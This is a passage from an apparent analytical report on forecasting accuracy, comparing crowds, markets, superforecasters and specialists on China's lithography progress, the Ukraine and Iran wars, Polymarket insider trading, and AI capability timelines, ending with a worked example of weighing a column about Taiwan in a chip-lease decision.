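Jensen Huang, by contrast, has said that China will develop its own advanced lithography machines by 2030 and that this "is just a matter of time", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools*. Huang's company wanted to sell chips to China, and his prediction supports the view that withholding them is pointless.

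Huang's prediction has a deadline, but "advanced" could refer to DUV or EUV machines. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, relays a report from The Information that Chinese manufacturers plan to ship about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. If those machines work, Huang will be right about DUV well before the deadline. If he meant EUV machines in volume production, the base rate suggests that he will be wrong by several years. An analyst in Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* places China even further back than the AI Futures Project does.

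The chip analyst Dylan Patel similarly predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully Chinese DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures Project points out that "pre-commercial" could have described ASML's own EUV machines from 2006 to 2019. The EUV part of Patel's prediction could come true with little more than the prototype China already has.

Even if Huang's date proves right, that will show that the controls backfired only if China got there sooner than it would have without them. Beijing had set itself the goal long before the controls. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2015 roadmap called for half of China's 90-nanometre lithography machines to be Chinese before 2020, and for domestic production of immersion DUV machines before 2025. China missed both targets. Its lithography is behind the schedule it set before the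 Netherlands blocked the first EUV sale in 2019. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls greatly sped up its progress, although the schedule may never have been realistic.

The backfire argument is better supported for other equipment. Chinese makers of etching, deposition and cleaning machines have had very strong sales as local factories replace foreign suppliers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) explains that this could matter because a protected home market lets firms cut costs and pay for research. SMIC's tests of Yuliangsheng's machine may be an early sign of the same shift in lithography. In 2023 a Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times that no factory had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine. A fair test of the backfire claim would track Chinese suppliers' share of each type of equipment before and after October 2022.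 The claim would probably do well on that test for cleaning machines and, so far, poorly for lithography. The five machines due in 2026 equal about 4% of the number of immersion systems ASML deploys in a typical year.

### Why specialists may do better here

China's progress in lithography should be easier to forecast than an invasion of Taiwan, which could follow from one decision by a few people in Beijing. A lithography machine must produce light, then print a working chip, then run for months in a factory. No leader can skip these stages, and ASML's records show roughly how long each one took, so someone who knows them can rule out many dates. The work also produces partial results every year, so specialists can find out that they were wrong and adjust. Specialists on a Taiwan war have had little chance to do that.

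Specialists are also better placed to recognise a false alarm. In December 2025 China's science ministry announced a contract for an SMEE machine with "800" in its model number, which started rumours that SMEE had sold a 28-nanometre machine. Later reporting suggested it was a much simpler model. The AI Futures Project advises forecasters to pay little attention to announcements and to watch how many domestic machines go into factories and produce real wafers.

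Tetlock's small study of long-range forecasts is consistent with this. Specialists had an advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons, which also take years of difficult engineering, but not in forecasting borders. That result and the panel's slight lead in RAND's contest are suggestive, but both come from very few events.

Specialists miss things too. China's EUV project had been running for about six years before the public learned of the prototype, and the news surprised analysts who had thought China needed a decade to catch up. Specialists' questions are also sometimes too vague. CSET asked seven industry experts in 2021 when China would have an "internationally competitive" lithography industry, a phrase so loose that the answers are nearly useless as forecasts. Much of the relevant knowledge is also public. The AI Futures Project built its base rates largely from published dates, and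 a careful generalist could have done the same.

Engineering knowledge should also be much more useful for forecasting the 2030s than for forecasting 2027. The Chinese manufacturers plan to have delivered about 25 immersion machines by the end of 2027, which would be a small addition to the several hundred DUV machines already in the country. Until then, Chinese chip output will depend much more on whether China can keep buying, upgrading and repairing ASML's machines. China can still import one older immersion model that is good enough for 7-nanometre chips, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, aims to stop that. A company estimating Huawei's output for 2027 therefore needs a forecast of what the US and Dutch governments will do, and an optics engineer has no special insight into that.

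## Forecasts of two wars that did happen, in Ukraine and Iran

There has been no war over Taiwan, so forecasts about it can't show which forecasters would see one coming. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and the US-Israeli attack on Iran on 28 February 2026 are better tests, because large crowds had put probabilities on both in advance. The crowds recognised that each war was likely, but they did badly at predicting how fast Russia would win and on which day the attack on Iran would come.

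### The crowd before the invasion of Ukraine

Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) opened on 11 December 2021 and drew 1,157 forecasters. Around then, US intelligence counted 70,000 Russian troops near the border and Ukrainian officials counted more than 90,000, according to the background section of RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31 2022*. The table gives the crowd's forecasts from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), with the Brier score for each forecast if scored alone.

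| Date | Probability of an invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January 2022 | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

Metaculus published these figures after the invasion to show that its forecasters had rated the danger higher than many commentators did, so it had an incentive to pick a question that went well. Over the question's whole life, the forecasts earned a more modest score of −6.1 on the baseline scale, where always answering 50% scores zero. That score corresponds to a typical forecast of about 48%.

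Even so, 35% was a bold forecast in December for an event as rare as one European state invading another, and a planner who read the 52% forecast in mid-January had five weeks to prepare. If a commentator had said 5% that day, the invasion would favour the crowd over the commentator by about ten to one. That is much stronger evidence than the peace over Taiwan has given.

Nick-Nolan (2021), in *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO and/or a*, asked forecasters on Good Judgment Open whether NATO or a member state would accuse Russian forces of invading. The site displays a final forecast of 100% for the right answer, but this is not evidence of foresight because the question closed at 05:00 UTC on 24 February, after the invasion had begun.

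The platforms also defined the event differently. RAND's question required at least 50,000 Russian troops. Good Judgment Open's had separate answers for an invasion of only the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk and for one that went further, a distinction that mattered to anyone with an office in Kyiv.

### Scholars, governments and sceptics

Most of the scholars who answered yes or no correctly predicted that Russia would use force in Ukraine. Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022), in *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, asked American international relations scholars between 16 December and 31 January whether Russia would use military force in the next year against Ukrainian forces or in new parts of Ukraine. Of the 378 who answered, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% didn't know. Specialists on the region gave nearly the same answers as the rest. The scholars' average confidence was 6.3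 on a scale from 0 to 10.

About half of the sample was asked about Taiwan instead, and only 11% of them expected China to use force. So in the same weeks and the same yes/no format, scholars were about five times as likely to expect the war that happened as one over Taiwan, which did not. The two answers together are better evidence of judgement than either alone.

The economist Tyler Cowen raised a good objection in his Marginal Revolution post *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*. The question could refer to a limited action, which many people were predicting at the time, and Cowen found it striking that the researchers hadn't asked about a full-scale invasion. A scholar who expected some extra fighting in the east would have said yes, so the share who expected a full-scale invasion was probably well below 56%.

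The general public did no worse. In the last ten days of January 2022, the European Council on Foreign Relations surveyed more than 5,500 people in seven EU countries, and majorities in six expected an invasion that year (Euronews, 2022). By then the troops were on television every evening, and people didn't need special training to find them alarming.

The US and British governments had been warning of an attack for weeks. On 22 January the British government accused Moscow of planning to install a pro-Russian leader in Kyiv, and on 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade. The next day the Metaculus crowd put the probability of an invasion at 75%, so anyone who believed Biden would have forecast more accurately than the crowd. This is only one event, but it is the opposite of the popular story in which amateurs outdo analysts with access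 to secrets.

It was hard to know whether to believe him. Ukraine's own president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic. The commentator Richard Hanania recalls that many people sceptical of US foreign policy in general didn't believe the intelligence. Hanania was persuaded instead by three articles that made the case from public evidence. In one, published on 12 January, the historian Adam Tooze argued that Russia was getting ready for conflict. In another, published on 18 January, the military analyst Rob Lee explained why Russia might think that waiting would make Ukraine harder to defeat.

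The sceptics also had a serious argument. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, a survey of what experts wrote that winter, finds that those who thought a large invasion unlikely mostly reasoned that Putin would not order one because it would foreseeably do massive harm to Russia, its people and its regime. They were right about the harm, but according to the survey they made too little allowance for the regime's growing taste for risk and its poor grasp of Ukrainian and Western views.

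The six superforecasters of 2021 made much the same argument about Taiwan. But the risk of a failed war deters a leader only if he sees that risk, and he may not if his subordinates tell him what he wants to hear. After Ukraine, the argument still deserves some weight, but less than it got in 2021.

### How quickly Kyiv would fall

Once the war had begun, forecasters turned to predicting how it would go. The blog Astral Codex Ten followed several crowd forecasts, and the table combines figures from two of its posts, *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) and *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022).

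| Event | 28 February | 14 March | 21 March | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyiv falls by April 2022 | 69% | 14% | 2% | No |
| At least three of six big cities fall by 1 June | 71% | 70% | 53% | No |
| Zelensky is no longer president on 22 April | 63% | 20% | 15% | No |
| Putin is still president in February 2023 | 71% | 80% | 80% | Yes |

On 28 February, the forecasts in the first three rows had an average Brier score of 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. All three followed from the belief that the Russian army would win quickly, so they amount to a single mistake.

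Much of the US government believed it as well. General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress in early February that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. The officials who correctly predicted the invasion were wrong about its result. Many of the sceptics who had not expected Russia to invade had a better idea of how badly an invasion would go for it.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares, and extremizing would have made this one worse. The factor of 2 used earlier would have raised the probability from 69% to 83% and the Brier score from 0.48 to 0.69.

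The crowd did well to lower its forecast of Russia taking Kyiv from 69% to 14% in two weeks, while the battle was still going on. It was slower to revise its forecast of Russia taking three of six major cities, though Russia never took a third. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* lists the six as Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kherson. That forecast barely moved when Kyiv held out, perhaps because Russia had already taken Kherson and was besieging Mariupol, and would then need only one more.

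For a company that depends on Taiwanese chips, the length of a war could matter as much as its likelihood. The first forecasts after a Chinese landing would probably rely on untested assumptions about both armies, as early forecasts about Ukraine did, and would be worth checking again within days.

### Whether and when in Iran

Polymarket let traders bet on a US strike on Iran by 63 deadlines in 2026, so its prices can be read as a forecast of when a strike would happen as well as whether it would. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) gives the prices from 21 February, a week before the strike.

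| Contract | Price on 21 February | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Strike by 28 February | 20% | 0.64 |
| Strike by 31 March | 63% | 0.14 |
| Strike by 31 December | 75% | 0.06 |

Together, the three prices imply a strike risk of roughly 3% a day until the end of February, 2.5% a day in March and about 0.1% a day for the rest of the year. Traders evidently expected a strike within five or six weeks but had very little idea which day it would come. If none came in that time, they seem to have thought there would probably be none that year.

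Polymarket traders still thought a US strike on Iran was unlikely in the week before it happened. On 23 February, bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported prices of 2% for a strike that day and 13% for one by the 27th. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) reports a price of 17% about an hour before the news broke on the 28th. With less than a day left before the deadline, that was around six times the daily risk of a week earlier. Traders had noticed the growing danger, but the price still implied odds of about five to one against a strike.

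This warning was more useful for some decisions than for others. A shipping company that wanted to keep its tankers out of the Gulf for a month could have acted on the 63%, but the 17% would have been little help to an airline deciding whether to fly over Iran that night.

Iran was fairly typical. Fan and colleagues collected 208 unscheduled armed-conflict events that happened and had Polymarket contracts. They used an AI agent to search for the first public report of each. One day before that report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of the events, compared with 100% of 51 central bank interest rate decisions, whose dates are public in advance.

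The 20% for 28 February can be split into a 75% chance of a strike by the end of the year and a 27% chance that, if one came, it would come by that date (0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20). Fan and colleagues scored the two parts separately across 282 sets of contracts and found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned timing.

Polymarket's advertised accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. In March 2025 the company reported that its prices were on the right side of 50% in 90.4% of markets a month before they closed. But 74% of its settled yes/no markets resolved as no, so always answering no would have been right 74% of the time without ever predicting a war. A week before the strike on Iran, 15 of the 25 contracts still open were on the right side of 50%. Only eight of the 18 that resolved as yes were priced above 50%.

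The share of real events that a market predicted is a more useful figure, but it has the opposite weakness, because someone who always predicts war will get a perfect score. A newspaper that quotes a market's record should give both that share and the number of false alarms.

### The surge before the strikes

The first strikes on Iran came at 06:15 UTC on a Saturday. Overton and Pan (2026) report in *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* that between 05:00 and 06:00, large sums went into Polymarket bets on an imminent attack. Six new accounts made about $1.2 million by buying "yes" on the 28 February contract, at prices as low as 10 cents. One of them, Magamyman, made its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke and earned about $553,000.

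At least some of these traders were probably not guessing. CTech, citing the blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps, reports that the suspicious accounts were all created that month and that most had only bet on the timing of the attack. In a similar case, US prosecutors in April 2026 charged a US Army master sergeant with using classified information about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, to make about $410,000 on Polymarket. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) calls this the first US federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. Israeli authorities have also indicted a civilian and an army reservist over bets allegedly based on wartime secrets.

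Some of the winners probably just kept betting until they were right. Hammerhead Intelligence describes a trader who joined on 8 February and lost bets on one date after another before finally making $385,000. Even one of the accounts that Bubblemaps flagged had lost a bet on an earlier date, which could mean that its owner was guessing or that the attack had been postponed.

Insiders do not always trade in these markets, either. *Empirical Evaluation of Deadline-Resolved Information Leakage on Documented Polymarket Insider Cases* (2026) examined a $269 million contract on whether US forces would enter Iran by 30 April. They entered on 3 April, in a covert operation connected with the rescue of an F-15E crew. A minute earlier the price was 33.5%, with no late jump.

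A prediction market can become accurate because a few people know a secret, and that accuracy may last only an hour. It inflates any score that uses the last price before an event. A company that orders chips six months ahead should judge the market by how accurate its prices were six months before an event, and ignore its record on the final day.

The other is that a sudden jump in a war contract, with no public news to explain it, is a reason to pay attention. An hour's warning could help an airline or an embassy, but it could also help the country about to be attacked, so governments have a strong motive to shut these markets down or punish the people who leak. If they succeed, the markets will become somewhat less accurate just before an attack.

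Defenders of the markets reply that they are meant to reward people for what they know, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) argues. Mitts and Ofir accept that this incentive makes the markets both accurate and open to abuse. Most informed traders aren't suspected of wrongdoing. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises a study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which found that 3.14% of them, or about 54,000, were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. The study considered only 1,950 accounts to be candidates for trading on non-public information.

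For Taiwan, even the last-hour warning is doubtful. In the Venezuelan and Iranian cases, the suspected leaks came mainly from the side that was about to attack. The people who knew the date of a Chinese attack would be in Beijing, and they would risk much harsher punishment than a fine for leaking it.

### Long shots that won half the time

The best-known statistic about insiders comes from the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), which examined all 435,672 markets that Polymarket settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. It defined a long shot as a purchase of at least $2,500 by one account within an hour, at an average price of 35 cents or less. Of the 66,425 such bets, 14% won. The win rate was 23.5% in election markets and 51.8% in military and defence markets.

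If prices were accurate, at most 35% of such bets should win. At those prices, someone who bet the same amount on every military long shot would have made a profit of at least 48%, which is far too much for a well-functioning market.

The timing also looked suspicious. In military markets, winning long shots outnumbered losing ones in five of the last six two-hour periods before the market closed. The group also studied the US strike on Iranian nuclear sites on 21 June 2025. Traders placed 19 long shots on the contracts for that day and the next two, mostly in the hours before the strike, and eight accounts made $1.8 million. They placed no long shots on "yes" in the Thursday contract and only one in the Friday contract, and "yes" lost in both.

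The authors concede that chance, luck and ordinary mispricing can also produce winning long shots. Donald Trump's victory in 2024 did so, because the markets had underrated him. There are further reasons for caution:

- The bets are not independent. One strike can settle many contracts at once, and all 19 bets on the June 2025 strike won or lost together. A handful of surprising attacks could lift the win rate a long way.
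- The group measured time back from when Polymarket settled a market, which can be well after the event. Some of the "last-minute" winners may simply have read the news faster than others. (In the June 2025 case, the group did remove bets made after the strike.)
- Other traders copy suspicious bets. In a follow-up, Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the group found that in markets on major military events the likely insiders bet first, and professional traders and automated accounts followed. Many winning bets may therefore come from people who had no secrets of their own.

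The follow-up tried to isolate the real insiders by looking for accounts that bet on only one or two kinds of market and won at least 75% of their long shots. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* reports that 152 such accounts were active in military markets and had won more than $8 million. More than half had placed their first long shot within two days of opening the account, which suggests that some may have had inside information. Their high returns are not further evidence of this, because the group selected the accounts for winning.

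Mitts and Ofir's figures have a milder form of this problem. The trades they flagged won 69.9% of the time, but profitability was one of the five signals they used to flag them. They say they can't rule out unlikely coincidences.

Fan and colleagues found no group of accounts whose trades helped to predict, beyond what the price already indicated, whether an event would happen within days. This limits what an outsider can gain by watching these accounts. The finding is consistent with the 52% figure if the secrets reach the market only in the last few hours. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which wants Congress to ban betting on war, has shown that prices in military markets are often too low just before an attack, but not how many of the winners are insiders.

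### Thin trading, manipulation and disputes

Manipulation is a smaller worry for the big war contracts because it would be expensive. Traders exchanged about $90 million on the 28 February contract alone. Many political markets are far smaller. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 80% of Polymarket's markets on the 2026 congressional races had fewer than 100 participating accounts, so a small amount of new money could swing the odds. A planner should check the trading volume before quoting a price, especially on an obscure question such as whether Washington will license a particular chip.

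Trading volume can also mislead. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades, in which accounts trade back and forth without changing what they own. Some people may also try to change the outcome instead of the price. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport temperature sensor to win a bet on the weather.

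Traders also have to guess how the platform will interpret its own rules. The price of the contract on US forces entering Iran had fallen almost to zero by 8 April, five days after they went in, and the contract resolved as yes on 9 April. Traders presumably hadn't expected a rescue mission to count. On Polymarket, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on such disputes, as Horvitz explains. If Chinese coast guard ships stopped tankers off Taiwan, traders on a "blockade" contract would be betting partly on whether those voters would count it as a blockade.

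## Forecasts of AI progress by specialists and generalists

A company deciding how many chips to order for 2028 needs to forecast what AI will be able to do by then, as well as wars and export rules. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political questions that stayed open for about three months, and their record on AI is weaker. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

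### Both groups on the same questions

Both forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists the same questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them. Each team also summarised its arguments in writing. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and good explanations. For dates after 2030, it instead rewarded participants for predicting each other's forecasts, because nobody could check the outcomes for years.

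In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Those figures are probably swapped, since Hadshar also reports that 88 superforecasters answered a question about an AI catastrophe. About 30 AI specialists answered that question, but only nine of them estimated when "advanced AI" would arrive. The comparison therefore sometimes relies on a handful of specialists.

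By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. MATH is a test of competition mathematics, MMLU has exam questions from dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts.

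| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to one. But all four depended on how fast AI improved in general, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than any single outcome, which favours the specialists by between two and four to one. Both groups forecast poorly. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the specialists' was 0.84.

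The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and Hadshar notes that estimates available in 2023 were already higher. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* later recorded $178 million for the first year it covered, about five times the superforecasters' median.

### A tie overall

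Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The climate questions probably help explain why the specialists did better on AI but only tied overall. Climate specialists expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50.

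Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate technology. The AI specialists may have done better partly because people tend to be enthusiastic about their own field, and AI happened to advance quickly in these years.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this to many of the questions being about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

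These scores don't help a planner decide whom to believe about the long-term dangers of AI, because the institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Some of the long-range forecasts were also inconsistent. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, experts gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 10% chance that it would do so before 2100.

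### Why the status quo is a poor guide to AI

Someone who assumes little will change will usually be right about wars, because in most six-month periods no war starts. The same assumption fails for anything that grows fast, and the error gets bigger every year.

The forecasts of training costs show how this happens. According to Hadshar, many forecasters estimated what the largest run cost at the time and then added "a modest multiplier". Hadshar also cites an analysis suggesting that the cost of the computing was doubling about every six months. If the largest run costs $10 million, multiplying by 3.5 gives the superforecasters' $35 million, while doubling every six months for two years gives $160 million. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 implied that spending would double only once every 8.4 years.

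Base rates can still work for AI if the forecaster uses the right one, which is how fast a measure has been rising. Many participants used a different one. One team wrote that its members disagreed mainly because some projected from recent trends while others took the "long view" that people had been making optimistic predictions about AI for about 75 years and had often been wrong. That record is a fair reason to doubt a date for human-level AI, but it is very weak evidence about whether next year's models will score higher on a mathematics test. Another team conceded that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

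The forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gives both groups an excuse. But superforecasters had made the same mistake elsewhere. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a contest in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on MATH and other tests between 2021 and 2023. At first, both AI experts and superforecasters greatly underestimated progress, and the true scores fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". By the second year, machine learning researchers had improved their forecasts, but superforecasters were still underestimating progress. The specialists' large first-year error suggests that they weren't merely enthusiastic about AI, and they seem to have learned from it faster than the superforecasters did.

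### One year ahead

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with the AI Futures Project and the website AI Digest to review 421 people's forecasts for 2025. The starting scores in the table include those of o3, an OpenAI model announced around the time of the survey.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
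|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
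| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, even though individuals couldn't do better than forecasting no change across the 2022 tournament.

AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through its newsletter and social media, so they were not a random sample. They were not a panel of senior specialists either, since the 73% who claimed some experience in AI usually had five years or less. Half of the group expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. This half was no more accurate about 2025 than the rest, so when someone expects human-level AI is not a useful sign of how well they'll predict next year's test scores.

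Forecasts that extend a past trend come out too low when growth speeds up. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, though correcting it to about $6.4 billion would not have made these forecasts accurate, since even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

The forecasters were also weaker on dangerous capabilities. Their median estimates of the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Risk ratings lack the long series of past results that forecasters can extend to predict test scores.

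### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize Problems

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), several times a year. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters between 18 August and 15 September 2025. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

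AI did so 14 months after the survey closed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, on 20 November 2026. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the experts' 60% is spread evenly over the years to 2040, it implies about a 5% chance of success that early.

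A 60% forecast of an event that happens gets a Brier score of 0.16, comfortably better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, whether the event comes in the first year or the last. The timing was the hard part to predict, as it was with the strike on Iran. A university planning its mathematics department would have cared a great deal whether the event came in 2026 or 2039.

The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. Some panelists may have expected a result within a year or two. Murphy and colleagues add that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI companies were warning about. The Riemann proof came much sooner than the median forecast implied, but one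 result is far too little evidence that the company heads are right about the rest.

### Specialists who were too slow and insiders who were too fast

Some of the AI Futures Project's forecasts have been too fast and others too slow. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

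During 2026, AI progressed faster than the same group had forecast. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

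Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in their most aggressive model. The speed-up reached this level five months earlier than in the scenario that had looked too fast in February. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

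METR's estimate was the biggest reason for the change, and it is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the speed-up were close to 1.3 times, much of the surprise at the change would disappear. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) collects other forecasters' revisions after the METR report and also finds many sceptics.

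Company leaders and other prominent figures have mostly erred by being too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest predictions about AI, and it had settled five by September. It graded four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
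- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025

Only one of the five predictions came true, the one about olympiad gold, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely. The five are a poor sample because they were chosen for being attention-grabbing, and wording like "join the workforce" leaves a lot of room for judgment about whether a prediction came true.

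Anthropic has also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now only months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term more precisely to make the prediction checkable, and put the chance of it coming true at around 6%.

Some specialists have lengthened their timelines when progress disappointed them. Greenblatt (2025) describes one such revision in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have let AI complete half of the software tasks that take a person eight hours by August. Greenblatt revised the timeline after progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate.

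Knowing the field evidently doesn't prevent large errors. But specialists who publish numbers and revise them have both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress, as one would expect from people following the evidence, whereas nearly all of superforecasters' published errors on AI have been underestimates.

The AI Futures Project's November forecasts can be scored on 1 January 2028, unless the whole AI industry pauses, as their authors want. Their forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a pause would make it impossible to score. Admiral Davidson's warnings would be impossible to score for the same reason if they helped to prevent a war.

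## How much weight to give commentary in an AI strategy decision

Suppose a company training AI models plans to buy chips throughout 2027, nearly all of them from factories in Taiwan. In December 2026 it is offered a lease on a data centre in Texas whose chips are already running. The lease would cost $60 million more than the company's current plan, but if Taiwan stopped exporting chips, it would keep much of the business going and cut the company's loss from $1.5 billion to $300 million. A well-known columnist has just written that China will move against Taiwan next year, and the company has to decide how much weight to give the column. The figures in this example are invented.

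### From the column to a starting forecast

The column gives a rough deadline but no probability, and "move against" could mean almost anything. The company doesn't need to know whether troops will land. It needs to know whether chips will arrive, so it rewrites the claim:

> Will Chinese military or coast guard action in 2027 cut exports of AI chips from Taiwan to less than half their 2026 level for at least 60 days? The answer will be based on Taiwan's customs figures.

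The wording includes the coast guard because a quarantine could stop chip shipments without a shot being fired. It also measures exports, regardless of what either government calls its actions, so the answer can't depend on a legal formality the way it did in the A800 question.

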